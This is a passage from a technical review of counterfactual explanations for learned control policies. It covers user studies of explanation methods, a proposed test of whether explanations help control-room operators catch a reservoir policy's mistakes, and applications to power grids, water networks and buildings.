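| Naming the cause of a failure | The reservoir spilled while the policy held. Why did it hold? | Whether the operator can do anything about the cause |
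| Choosing the better agent | Which of two policies should run during the flood season? | Whether the operator would notice a single bad decision |
| Overriding correctly | The policy holds today. Follow it or open the gates? | Whether the operator had the right reason |
| Satisfaction, trust and workload | How useful was the explanation, and how tiring was the task? | Whether any decision improved |

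A prediction score should be compared with a baseline. If the policy keeps the gates shut on nine days out of ten, someone who knows nothing about the policy can answer "hold" every time and get 90% right. The test should therefore contain about as many openings as holds, and some of the states should be close to the decision boundary.

Overriding is closest to what operators do. A single percentage of correct choices can hide the most important result, though. Suppose an operator sees 20 cases, and the policy is right in 15 and wrong in 5. Without explanations, the operator follows 12 of the right decisions and overrides 3 of the wrong ones, for 15 correct choices. With explanations, the operator follows all 15 right decisions but overrides only 1 of the wrong ones, for 16 correct choices. The score rises, but the operator now lets through four mistakes instead of two. A study can detect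 this overreliance only if it includes cases where the policy is wrong and reports them separately. None of the studies below asked anyone to override a running agent.

Similarly, a higher average score on a trust questionnaire isn't good or bad by itself, because more trust is an improvement only if the policy deserves it and is otherwise dangerous.

### Finding a fault that the explanation shows

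Explanations helped a lot in a study by Singh and colleagues, set in a virtual kitchen where an agent fails after someone moves, blocks or removes an object. Seventy people recruited online watched a video of each failure and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent had expected to see. Participants identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

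| What had changed | Correct with expected pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| An object the agent didn't need was missing | 27% | 3% |
| A needed object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked a needed object | 62% | 27% |
| A needed object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The group with the extra pictures also reported a lower workload, and both groups took about three and a half minutes per failure.

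The comparison group's task was hard because they had to say what was different about a kitchen without a picture of how it used to look. The generated pictures supplied that "before" image, but an ordinary photograph of the training kitchen, which no group received, might have worked as well. So the study shows that knowing what the agent expects helps people a lot, but not that they need a reverse world model to find out. For the reservoir, a list of the ranges that each reading covered during training would be a simple substitute to test first.

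The failures were also unusually simple. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents (trained them so narrowly that any change would disrupt their behavior), and each failure had one cause. Participants already knew that something had gone wrong, which an operator usually has to notice first. They did not have to repair the kitchen or get the agent to finish making the coffee, and Singh and colleagues write that they did not directly study whether people can correct an agent by changing its environment.

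People who saw the extra pictures trusted the agent more, although it had failed in every scenario they watched. Perhaps this was because they now knew when it would fail, which would be a sensible reason. They may also have just liked getting explanations. A questionnaire can't distinguish these two reasons, but asking people when they would let the agent work unsupervised could help do so.

Olson and colleagues tested whether explanations help people identify a flawed agent. Their 60 participants, about half of them undergraduates, played Space Invaders for five minutes and then watched one video of a normal agent and one of an agent that couldn't see its own ship. They said which agent was malfunctioning and what it couldn't see. They then went through 20 screenshots with explanations, ticked the objects each agent seemed to pay attention to, looked at a tally of their ticks, and answered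 the two questions again.

Half of the participants saw generated counterfactual pictures. In this group, 57% picked the flawed agent before the explanations and 90% did afterwards. Nobody had identified the specific flaw from the videos, but 60% identified it after the explanations. The other half saw the most similar recorded frame in which the agent acted differently. Their share of correct answers fell from 63% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance. (The text of the paper also claims a significant improvement for this group, which its own table contradicts.)

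Everyone did the same exercise with the ticks and the tally, so the exercise alone can't explain the gain. The generated pictures made the flaw easy to see because the flawed agent's ship never moved in them. In the recorded frames, the ship could be in a different place, and so could many other objects irrelevant to the decision. Olson and colleagues had 25 million frames to choose from and still often found nothing similar enough. A utility that shows its operators the most similar recorded day should therefore also show how much that day differs, and omit the explanation if the difference is large.

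### Predicting what the agent will do

An operator who can predict what the policy will do has less need to read an explanation every day. RACCER tested whether explanations help people make such predictions, using the small grid game with the dragon and comparing its reachable states with the ones GANterfactual-RL generates. Excluding people who failed attention checks, there were 121 participants. They studied ten explained states for each of two agents, then predicted the agents' actions in new states without explanations.

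The RACCER group predicted 76.2% of the actions correctly and the other group 70.9%, a small but statistically significant difference. When asked which agent would finish at the lowest cost and which would finish fastest, the RACCER group got 53% right and the other group 59%. This difference was not significant, and both scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing between two agents. Participants could apparently predict most of an agent's moves without recognising its priorities. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much people learned from either kind of explanation.

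"Even if" explanations, which psychologists call semifactuals, describe a change that would not have altered the action. For example, even if storage had been 93% today, the reservoir policy would have kept the gates shut. Together with the counterfactual at 94%, this shows the operator that the policy switches actions between 93% and 94%. Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024), in *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, expect semifactuals to help people save resources. For example, a farmer could learn that the yield would be the same even with less fertiliser.

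They tested three ways of producing semifactuals on 90 people, again in the dragon game. One program searched the agent's possible futures, another searched alternative pasts, and the third was an existing method for supervised learning. Participants who had studied these explanations correctly predicted 77.6%, 75.0% and 68.6% of the agent's actions, respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant, though with about 30 people in each group, a real difference of nine points could easily go undetected. No group saw counterfactuals, and none went without explanations. Comparing the 77.6% with RACCER's 76.2% doesn't show which kind of explanation works better, because the participants answered questions about different states.

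Semifactuals carry a particular risk for operators. They make an outcome seem more correct and harder to change, according to psychological research by McCloy and Byrne that Gajcin and colleagues cite. An operator can easily take "Even if storage had been 93%, the policy would have held" as a reason to hold, but the statement would be just as true if holding were a mistake.

### Recognising what the agent is after

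Huber and colleagues tested whether counterfactual pictures show people what an agent is trained to do. They used three Pacman agents with different rewards. One was rewarded for the normal game score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most, one for eating power pills, and one for staying alive. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's games and named up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. For each agent, they got a point if they chose the object its reward depended on and no wrong one, for a maximum of three points.

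People who saw only the original moments scored 0.8 on average. Those who also saw pictures from GANterfactual-RL scored 1.65, and those who saw pictures from the older method of Olson and colleagues scored 1.18. The score of 1.18 is surprising because the agents usually don't choose the target action in the older method's pictures. Pictures that mostly fail as explanations may still draw people's attention to the right object, so a good user study score can't replace running the policy on the counterfactual state to check which action it chooses.

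How Huber and colleagues excluded participants may have widened the gap. They started with 30 people in each group and removed anyone who never looked at a counterfactual, gave nonsensical answers or finished suspiciously fast. The first criterion applied only to people who were offered counterfactuals. They removed seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the group without explanations, so the remaining GANterfactual-RL participants may have been more diligent on average.

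The better understanding didn't lead to better choices. Participants chose which of two agents should play for them if they wanted to score more points or survive longer, and no group did significantly better than another. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing well requires knowing the game as well as the agent. Hunting blue ghosts earns so many points that an aggressive agent can outscore one that survives longer, but many people assume that the longer-surviving agent will score more. Reservoir operators know what a given strategy does to the water, so they might succeed where these participants failed, but that would have to be tested.

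### Correcting a chain of events

The results are much less encouraging when people have to work out how to prevent a failure. Gajcin and Dusparic showed 60 people ten simulated car crashes with explanations. Half saw ACTER's counterfactual sequences, which named an earlier action and what the car should have done instead. The others saw the same explanations without the alternative, so they learned only which action to change. Everyone then looked at new crashes without explanations and chose which action to change and what to replace it with.

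| | Counterfactual sequences | Action to change only |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Prevented the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

If the groups were equal in size, each gave 270 answers, and one group found the right action only one more time than the other. With this many answers, a gain as large as the one in the kitchen study would have been obvious, but a gain of five points would probably have been hard to distinguish from chance.

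The counterfactuals may still have taught people something. ACTER covered the last five actions before each crash, so if participants chose among the same five, guessing would have been right about 20% of the time. Both kinds of explanation may have helped equally, or people may have worked out the right action from the traffic. A third group without explanations would have settled this. But the extra information in the counterfactuals, which an operator would want in an incident review, made no measurable difference to how participants did on new cases.

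Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the task was too complex for counterfactuals alone, since participants had to connect several states and actions with an outcome. They wonder whether people who know reinforcement learning would do better. For control rooms, testing people who know the plant would be more useful.

### Satisfaction and false confidence

People who saw ACTER's counterfactuals rated them as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable than the other group rated theirs. The ACTER group was also significantly more confident that they understood the agent, but they did no better than the other group. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying because it could lead people to rely on a system they don't understand.

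Psychologists have looked for the same effect in simpler systems. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four experiments in which participants saw a series of cases, each with an AI system's inputs, its decision and an explanation. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, then predicted the system's decisions in new cases, for example whether it would judge someone to be over or under a limit. This design separates how helpful an explanation seems from what people learn from it. According to Gajcin and Dusparic, the results showed that counterfactuals can give people false confidence in their predictions.

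People probably turn a counterfactual into a rule, such as "the gates open at 94%", and forget that it assumes the other readings stay the same. A good test should therefore include a question where the obvious rule gives the wrong answer, followed by a question about how sure the operator is.

Towers and colleagues measured confidence more thoroughly than the other studies, although none of the four methods they tested was counterfactual. They trained Ms. Pacman agents for four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw one game situation at a time, with an explanation of the agent's decision, and had to identify the agent's goal. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. In the table, "confident answers" are those that participants marked as confident or very confident.

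| Explanation | Correct | Share of confident answers | Correct among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that influenced the action most | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

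When people were given the description of the next action, they were confident more than half the time but were correct barely more often than if they had guessed. They rated their understanding of the description at 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.56 for the video, which led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The expected rewards came second in accuracy but last in every rating. Choosing a method by questionnaire would therefore have correctly favored the video, but it would also have placed two methods with near-chance accuracy above the expected rewards, which did somewhat better.

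The averages don't show how people got their answers. The expected rewards worked well only for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because only its rewards were negative and participants just had to notice the minus sign. With the description of the next action, people recognised the surviving agent almost half the time, but they also chose "survive" far more often than any other answer. A control-room test could go wrong in the same way if operators tend to suspect the river gauge and the gauge is the cause in most of the cases.

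In other studies, participants' satisfaction did not match their performance. Huber and colleagues' participants understood the Pacman agents better with GANterfactual-RL's pictures but were no more satisfied than people who saw no counterfactuals, and the reported statistics suggest they were less satisfied. In the Space Invaders study, all 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including the 30 who had, if anything, become worse at spotting the flawed agent. Satisfaction still matters because operators will ignore a display they dislike, but it can only show whether they are likely to use the display.

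Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, measured only which kind of explanation people preferred. They showed 17 personal contacts six scenes in which an automated home or office did something unexpected. In one scene, the lights were at 70%. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual was that the lights would be at 100% if someone had connected a device to the projector. Participants ranked causal explanations, counterfactual explanations and no explanation.

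Participants did not clearly favor either causal or counterfactual explanations. They rated the wording of causal explanations much higher (4.24 out of 5, against 2.94), but the content of counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53). They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when these named something they could change. A control room might therefore show a short causal explanation during an alarm and keep the counterfactual for a quieter moment, but with 17 participants this is only an idea to test. The building also followed fixed rules rather than a learned policy, and Trapp and colleagues told participants beforehand that every explanation was correct, so they had no reason to question any of them.

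### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Explanation on screen during the test | What the comparison group saw | Did performance improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Find what changed in the kitchen | Yes | Video and snapshots | Yes, a lot |
| Olson and colleagues | Find the flawed agent | Just before | Recorded frames; both groups also answered before any explanation | Yes, with generated pictures |
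| Huber and colleagues | Name the object the agent cares about | Yes | Original moments only | Yes |
| Huber and colleagues | Choose an agent for a purpose | Yes | Original moments only | No |
| RACCER | Predict the next action | No | Other counterfactuals | Slightly |
| Gajcin and colleagues | Predict the next action | No | Other semifactuals | Not measurably |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | Prevent a crash | No | The same explanation without the alternative | No |

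The clear gains all come from tasks where people could read the answer, or nearly read it, from the explanation. The picture of the expected kitchen contained the missing object, and the flawed agent's ship stood still. In the tests without explanations on the screen, people had to remember what they had seen and apply it to a new state. Operators need to do both. If they have a day to decide, they can read an explanation of that day's action, so the kitchen study is the better guide. The driving study is closer to what happens when an alarm leaves them two minutes and they have to rely on what they learned from earlier explanations.

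The comparison group also explains part of the pattern. Singh and colleagues compared an explanation with no explanation, which allows for a large difference. RACCER and ACTER were tested against other explanations, which may have worked fairly well themselves. Developers choosing between methods need to compare explanations with each other. A utility deciding whether to buy an explanation system needs a comparison with no explanation, and the baseline should be the screens its operators already use.

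The tasks also differ in how many steps of reasoning they require. Spotting a missing object takes one comparison, while preventing a crash requires finding the right moment, choosing another action, and imagining how the other cars would then move. Similarly, reservoir operators may find "why did the policy hold today?" easier to answer than "which release last week would have prevented the spill?" For the second question, they probably need a simulator to try out their own answers, as well as an explanation to read.

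None of these studies tested operators at their own plant. Most participants came from online platforms, had no experience with the agent, and spent less than an hour on it. Operators know the system far better, so they may need fewer explanations and may notice sooner when one makes no sense. They also have habits and responsibilities, and other alarms to attend to. We can't tell from these studies whether the effects would be larger or smaller in a control room.

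### A test for a control room

A utility can run a useful test with its own staff, a simulator and a few dozen prepared cases. Choosing the cases is the most important part, because most days are uneventful. If the policy is wrong on 2% of days, a random sample of 40 days would contain fewer than one mistake on average. The test should therefore include several kinds of mistakes, at a much higher rate than in normal operation. These five cases use the reservoir policy, and the readings are storage, forecast and river level.

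| Case | Readings | Policy | Explanation on screen | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 78%, 40, 2.0 m | hold | It would open at 98% storage. | Follow |
| Nearly full | 95%, 60, 2.0 m | open | It would hold at 93% storage. | Follow |
| The gauge reads 3.0 m, but a camera shows the river at 2.0 m | 95%, 60, 3.0 m | hold | It would open at a forecast of 95 or a river level of 2.1 m. | Open, and report the gauge |
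| A crew is working on the riverbank | 90%, 50, 1.0 m | open | It would hold at 87% storage. | Hold until the crew has left |
| A storm warning has arrived, but the forecast doesn't include it yet | 88%, 60, 2.0 m | hold | It would open at 94% storage. | Open |

All five explanations are correct. In the gauge case, the explanation points to the problem, but only because the program gives an answer for each variable. The smallest change is in the forecast, so a program that reported only the smallest change would draw attention away from the gauge. In the last two cases, the explanation contains nothing about the danger. If operators override less often in these cases when they see an explanation, the explanation is giving them false confidence.

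The test could run as follows:

1. Senior staff who won't take part write down the correct response to each case, using the simulator where the outcome is uncertain. They do this before anyone sees the explanations, and drop cases they can't agree on.
2. The organisers divide the cases into two sets of equal difficulty, with 12 correct and 8 wrong decisions in each. Half the operators work through the first set with their usual screen and the second with explanations added. The other half start with explanations.
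3. In each case, the operator first sees only the readings and any other information from the plant, and chooses an action. The screen then shows the policy's action, with or without an explanation, and the operator decides whether to follow it, override it or report a fault.
4. The operator rates how sure they are, and the program records the time. A few cases have a short time limit, as in a real alarm.
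5. At the end, the explanations disappear and operators predict the policy's action in ten new states. One should be 94% storage with the river at 3 metres, where the policy holds.
6. Operators fill in short questionnaires on satisfaction, trust and workload last, so that these don't influence their decisions.

If operators choose an action before reading the explanation, researchers can see whether they changed their minds and in which direction. An operator who wanted to hold because of the crew, then switched to "open" after reading the explanation, has been misled, which the final answer alone wouldn't reveal.

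Operators who start with explanations will remember some of what they learned when they switch to the usual screen. This makes the usual screen look better than it is, so the organisers should also compare the two groups on the first set alone. If there are enough staff, a third group could see a plain statement of the cause, such as "the high river is keeping the gates shut". That would show whether a counterfactual is worth the extra effort to read.

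The results should list four figures for each screen: right decisions followed, right decisions overridden, wrong decisions overridden and wrong decisions followed. They should also give the share of correct answers among those the operator was sure of, since a low share indicates false confidence. The utility should decide beforehand what counts as success. A reasonable rule is that operators must catch more of the policy's mistakes with explanations than without, and must not override noticeably more of its right decisions. If either condition isn't met, the explanations have failed the test, even if operators report high satisfaction.

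A small plant may have only 12 operators. With 8 wrong decisions in each set, they would have 96 chances to catch a mistake on each screen. If operators catch about half of the mistakes without explanations, a test of this size would probably detect an improvement of 20 percentage points but not one of 5. Several utilities with similar plants could pool their results. Otherwise, the organisers should report the range of effects consistent with the data and not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that explanations are harmless.

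Operators will also be more suspicious in a test where two decisions in five are wrong than on an ordinary shift. After a successful test, the utility can show operators the explanations in the control room for a few months while the policy only recommends actions. A trainer can occasionally replay a prepared mistake during quiet hours, with the operators' prior consent and on a screen that isn't connected to the gates. If operators catch fewer of these mistakes over time, they have probably stopped reading the explanations critically.

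## Use in power grids, water systems and buildings

Marzari and Marchesini expect power grids and water monitoring to need learned policies, because renewable energy and extreme weather are making these systems more dynamic and less certain, and traditional tools have trouble keeping up. Reinforcement learning could provide controllers that adapt, but neural networks are opaque, which hinders their deployment. Marzari and Marchesini therefore want developers to work closely with operators and give them explanations they can trust, and they think counterfactual explanations are very promising. Their short position paper includes no experiments and no explanation method for these systems.

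Opacity isn't the only obstacle. On realistic grids, the policies themselves still perform badly.

### A power grid in simulation

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage over long distances, and its lines meet at substations. The operator has to keep every line within its thermal limit, keep the voltage in a safe range, and balance generation with demand (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). An overloaded line heats up and may sag dangerously close to the ground. The operator can't send power from a particular generator to a particular town, because physics determines how power spreads over the lines. If two equal lines share 160 megawatts and one fails, the other has to carry all 160.

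Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, created a standard set of power-grid control tasks for comparing agents. They worked with several grid operators and used simulation software from RTE, which runs the French transmission grid. An agent controls a grid of 14, 36 or 118 substations for a month, in five-minute steps. Some lines are out of service for maintenance, and in some tasks a random line fails without warning. If a line stays overloaded for more than two steps, the simulator disconnects it, which may overload others. The run ends early if the grid can't meet demand or breaks into separate parts. The agent earns reward for each step the grid survives and for spare capacity on the lines, and loses reward for the cost of its actions.

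One way to relieve a line is redispatch, which changes the output of power stations and is expensive. Switching is almost free. The agent can disconnect or reconnect a line, or it can split a substation by dividing its equipment between two busbars, the conductors that join everything inside it. For a substation with $N_{lines}$ lines, $N_g$ generators and $N_l$ loads, the number of possible layouts is

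$$N=2^{N_{lines}+N_g+N_l-1}-2^{N_g+N_l}-1$$

The first term is the number of ways to assign the equipment to two busbars, halved because swapping the busbars changes nothing. The subtraction removes unusable layouts, such as a generator on a busbar without a line. Four lines, two generators and one load give 64 − 8 − 1 = 55 layouts. Each additional piece of equipment roughly doubles the number, and a large substation can have more than 65,000. On the largest grid, the agent has up to 73,357 switching actions.

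Marchesini and colleagues tested standard algorithms limited to the 50 most promising actions. On the 14-substation grid, the best agent kept the power on for 74% of the month, and for 99% with an added rule to do nothing while every line was below 95% of its capacity. On the larger grids, no agent kept the power on for more than 29% of the month, or about eight days, even with such rules. Training was limited to 48 hours, so longer training might have helped. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) tested an agent that simulates possible futures before it acts. At its peak, it kept the power on for 98.43% of a four-week run on the small grid.

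Explanations of a policy that fails after eight days would mainly help its developers. The simulated grids are also simpler than real ones, which can have thousands of substations. Marchesini and colleagues point out that their data are synthetic and that real operators can't connect every piece of equipment to every busbar.

### What a grid explanation should contain

When a line is at 97% of its limit, the agent might recommend splitting substation 3, and the operator might wonder why it doesn't leave the grid alone. If the controller has a rule to leave the grid alone while all lines are below 95%, the nearest counterfactual state is one where the line is just under 95%. That answer is correct, but it describes a rule the operator probably already knows and reveals nothing about the neural network. The operator learns more by naming another intervention as the target action, such as splitting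 substation 5, which staff have always used to relieve this line.

Accepting any different action as the alternative would work even worse with 73,357 actions than with the 250 in the bike-sharing simulation. The nearest alternative may be another layout of substation 3 with one cable moved to the other busbar. A program could instead group the actions by substation and search for the nearest state in which the agent acts at a different substation.

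The program also can't change one line's loading alone, because the flows on other lines would change too. It should change demand or generation instead, recalculate the flows, and only then query the policy. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) applies a similar method to software that schedules power stations by solving equations. To answer "Why was this generator not dispatched?", the paper's program looks for the smallest change in demand that would have changed the optimal schedule. This requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, since every candidate demand has its own best schedule. Starting from previously solved cases made the search much faster and produced explanations where conventional methods were too slow. For a learned policy, a query to a neural network would replace the inner problem, but the operator could read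 the answer in the same way.

Operators also need to know what each action would lead to. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* compares actions from the same state just after one or two components have failed.

This 2026 study separately simulates doing nothing, redispatching power stations and reconnecting a line, with the same demand and initial failure each time. After the first action, the simulated operator does nothing more. This isolates the effect of that action, but a working agent would act again five minutes later, so the program should also simulate the policy choosing the later actions.

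For the imagined line, a useful explanation could look like this:

| Part of the explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's action and the target action | Split substation 3, not substation 5 |
| A change that would have led to the target action | The wind farm produces 140 megawatts instead of 180, with all flows recalculated |
| Highest line loading in the next hour | 88% after splitting substation 3, 93% after splitting substation 5, 106% after doing nothing |
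| What happens if one more line fails | After splitting substation 3, one possible failure would overload another line. After splitting substation 5, none would. |
| What has to stay the same | No line goes out for maintenance within the hour |
| When the operator can reverse the action | After 15 minutes |

The fourth row could change the operator's mind. Operators must keep the grid able to withstand the failure of any single component, a requirement known as N-1 security. RL2Grid's simulated opponent cuts lines only at random, so an agent could learn to prefer the lower loading and ignore a failure it rarely met in training. The operator couldn't tell this from the 140-megawatt figure.

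The explanation also has to arrive quickly. In RL2Grid, the simulator disconnects an overloaded line after about ten minutes. Agents that simulate futures have already explored some alternatives, which a program could show at once. But every invented state requires a new search, and the basic version of the agent that Zetto and colleagues tested runs up to 250 simulations per decision. At that rate, the 377 queries that were enough for the reservoir would take up to 94,250 simulations.

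Zetto and colleagues also found that their agent learned fastest when it received only the line loadings. That leaves 20 variables to explain on the small grid. The operator would still want an explanation in terms of demand, generation or switches, so the program would have to translate the line loadings into those terms.

### Asking questions in ordinary language

Few operators will know whether answering their question requires changing the state or running a simulation. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) let users type their question, and a language model chooses the method. They tested this on a simulation of four connected water tanks. Two pumps supply the tanks, and water flows down from the upper two into the lower two. The policy sets each pump's voltage every 20 seconds to keep the lower tanks at levels the operator has chosen. Each pump affects several tanks, so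 correcting one level can disturb another.

Five instances of a language model share the work. A coordinator picks the explanation tool and its settings, and an explainer describes the resulting charts in words. If the question requires new program code, a coder writes it, an evaluator checks that it does what the user asked, and a debugger suggests corrections. Some tools rank the variables that influenced an action or split the expected reward by objective and time. The others simulate three kinds of counterfactual:

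- **A different action:** "What if we set pump 1 to 2.5 volts?" The program keeps that voltage for a chosen period.
- **A different style of behaviour:** "Why don't we get a more conservative behaviour?" The program smooths or exaggerates the recorded voltages.
- **A different policy:** "Why don't we use an on-off controller?" The coder writes a controller that switches between two fixed voltages depending on the state, and the program runs it in the simulator.

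For the second kind, the program uses

$$a_t^{new}=a_{t-1}^{new}+\alpha\,(a_t^{prev}-a_{t-1}^{new})$$

where $a_t^{prev}$ is the recorded voltage and $a_t^{new}$ the altered one. The language model translates "conservative" into an $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and "aggressive" into one above 1. If the policy raised a pump from 4 to 6 volts and left it there, the altered voltages would be:

| Step | Recorded | $\alpha=0.3$ | $\alpha=1.5$ |
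|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 4.60 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 5.02 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 5.31 | 6.25 |

The formula reshapes voltages that the policy chose for the original water levels. If the levels turn out differently, a policy trained to be cautious would respond, but the altered pumps don't. The word "cautious" can also be misread, since a reservoir operator who asks for more cautious behaviour before a storm probably wants an early release, whereas this formula would make the gates move more slowly. The screen should show how the program interpreted the question.

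In one example, the level in a lower tank moved away from its target before moving towards it. Kim and colleagues asked for the opposite behaviour to prevent this. In simulation, this helped that tank but made the same problem worse in the other, so control was worse overall. This is a good use of a counterfactual outcome, because the operator can see why an odd-looking action was reasonable.

The on-off controller ran for only 200 seconds of an 8,000-second simulation before the learned policy took over again. That covers ten decisions, which is too few to judge whether the simpler controller could replace the policy. An operator considering a replacement needs a much longer comparison over many target levels.

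Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator ten times on 90 questions they had generated themselves. They report that with the model GPT-4.1 it chose the right kind of tool for 96.7% of questions. Their detailed results list 97.5% when the instructions included a few solved examples and 96.6% when they didn't. The smallest model they tried scored 85.0% without examples. Most mistakes were on requests about styles of behaviour, such as "keep the same action", which another tool could also have handled. GPT-4.1 extracted the settings correctly every time. For replacement policies, they tried ten requests seven times each and allowed up to ten attempts at writing the code. The debugger significantly reduced the number of attempts and failures.

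These figures measure whether the software ran the intended analysis, not whether operators ask such questions, understand the answers or make better decisions. The three experiments had no participants, and the researchers themselves judged the quality of the explanations, using selected examples. A fluent answer may increase the false confidence that user studies have found with other explanations.

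TalkToAgent also has no tool for finding a counterfactual state. An operator who asks how high the water would have to be for the policy to slow a pump could get a ranking of the variables, but not a water level. Adding such a tool would be fairly simple, since the policy is available and its state has only six values.

### Explaining an alarm in a water network

Operators of water networks often have to work out what happened before deciding what to do. In *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks*, Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2025) explain the outputs of software that detects leaks and faulty sensors. The software doesn't control pumps or valves, so the explanations concern models of the sensors rather than a policy.

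It works in several stages:

1. A model learns to predict the pressure at each sensor from the readings of the others.
2. If predictions and readings disagree, the software reports an event.
3. The program finds a small change to the readings that would have prevented the alarm. Artelt and colleagues call this a counterfactual fingerprint.
4. A classifier uses the fingerprint to identify the type of event. It has learned from leaks and sensor faults simulated in a digital model of the network.
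5. A second counterfactual shows how the fingerprint would have to differ for the classifier to reach another diagnosis.

One set of changes to the readings has to satisfy all the sensor models at once, whereas ordinary counterfactual methods explain one output at a time. If correcting a single pressure reading would silence every alarm, this suggests a faulty sensor. If the program has to raise the readings of several neighbouring sensors, a leak is more likely. An operator who knows that a crew replaced one of these sensors yesterday can consider that alongside the pattern of changes and correct the diagnosis.

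Artelt and colleagues apply the method to L-Town, a realistic benchmark network. They expect explanations to matter because operators who can't see why an algorithm raises an alarm tend to overestimate how many events it misses.

The same idea could be used at a reservoir before anyone questions the policy. If the river gauge's reading is inconsistent with those from the gauges upstream, the program can warn the operator that the policy is acting on a doubtful reading. The screen should keep explanations of the alarm separate from explanations of the policy, because "the alarm would have stopped at a river level of 2.1 metres" and "the gates would have opened at 2.1 metres" look almost alike but concern different software.

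### Replacing the neural network with a tree

A utility may not need to explain a neural network if a readable policy can do the same job. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network on the 14-substation grid, then trained a decision tree to imitate it. The tree learned from states with at least one line above 85% of its limit, since those are the states where decisions matter. Each of its 100 leaves gives one of 219 actions.

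The tree performed better than the neural network it was copied from, although readable copies often perform worse than the original, as the tree for the Mario game did. The network kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 37 of 100 test runs, the tree in 59, and a controller that never acted in 3. Dmitruka and Freivalds give the plausible explanation that the network's training was incomplete. The network still chose its actions partly at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. Always using the network's most likely action would show how much of the gap comes from this randomness. A fully trained network might beat the tree.

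However, the tree does not reliably explain the network's decisions. The two agreed on the best action in 78.3% of the stressed test states, and in the rest an explanation taken from the tree would be about a different action. The network also relies mainly on line loadings, while the tree relies mainly on which busbar each piece of equipment is connected to. A counterfactual for the tree might therefore move a cable to the other busbar when only a lower loading would have changed the network's action. These differences don't matter if the utility replaces the network with the tree, because the explanation then describes the controller in use.

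A decision tree also makes the search for counterfactual states much easier. Each end point has a list of conditions, such as a line loading below 0.9 or a cable on busbar 2. The program goes through the end points that lead to the target action, changes only the readings that violate their conditions, and keeps the smallest change. With 100 end points, this takes at most 100 short calculations and always finds the nearest state if each reading can change independently. On a grid, the program still has to check that the new combination of readings is physically possible.

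Counterfactuals are still useful when operators can read the tree, because some of its paths contain up to 18 conditions and an operator in a hurry would rather know which one or two would have to change. A readable tree can also be unsafe. In one successful run, this one briefly let a line exceed 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds call for hard limits on the tree's actions, checks against possible failures, and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar states. They also warn that rules based mostly on busbars may work badly when demand and generation change but the connections stay the same. They tested only the smallest grid, and a tree for tens of thousands of actions could be much harder to read.

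A utility choosing a controller would be sensible to try the readable policy first and compare it with the neural network on the plant's hardest cases. If the neural network is clearly better, its explanations should come from the network itself.

### What building managers need

*Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) draws on two Austrian projects that use AI to control heating, ventilation and lighting. Mistakes by these systems are rarely dangerous, but they are hard to undo and can waste energy, wear out equipment or make people uncomfortable. Facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort, so they have to understand the system's decisions, override them when necessary, and justify failures to tenants or regulators. Managers who don't trust the controller will switch it off, even if it performed well in tests.

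These findings come from practical experience and discussions with project partners, and Zech and colleagues don't claim to have used a formal method. One project involves a university building with irregular occupancy and too few sensors, where policies that looked promising in simulation did worse than expected.

Zech and colleagues prefer policies that people can understand from the start, because explanations added afterwards are only approximations. That objection applies to methods that copy the network or estimate the influence of each variable, but a counterfactual is exact for the state it describes if the program has checked it by running the policy on that state. For example, a manager might read that the heating started at 5:00 and would have started at 6:00 if it had been 2 °C outside instead of −4 °C. This is enough to answer a tenant's complaint about the energy bill, but the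 manager can't use it to predict what the policy will do on a day when the building is empty.

Buildings also react slowly, so the manager may have to wait hours to see whether an override worked. Zech and colleagues recommend a digital twin, a simulation updated with sensor readings. The manager could use it to compare starting the heating at 5:00 and at 6:00 from the building's current state. They also recommend switching to a simple rule-based controller when sensor data become unreliable. The explanation program has to detect this switch, or it will explain a policy that no longer controls the building.

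Occupants need simpler explanations than managers do, such as a plain sentence or a small display. In the smart-home study, people tended to prefer counterfactuals that named something they could change, which suggests mentioning an open window before mentioning the weather.

Zech and colleagues say that AI control is still rarely deployed in real buildings, although they mention successes in data-centre cooling. None of the studies described here gave operators counterfactual explanations of a learned policy that was running a real grid, water system or building.

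### Who answers for the decision

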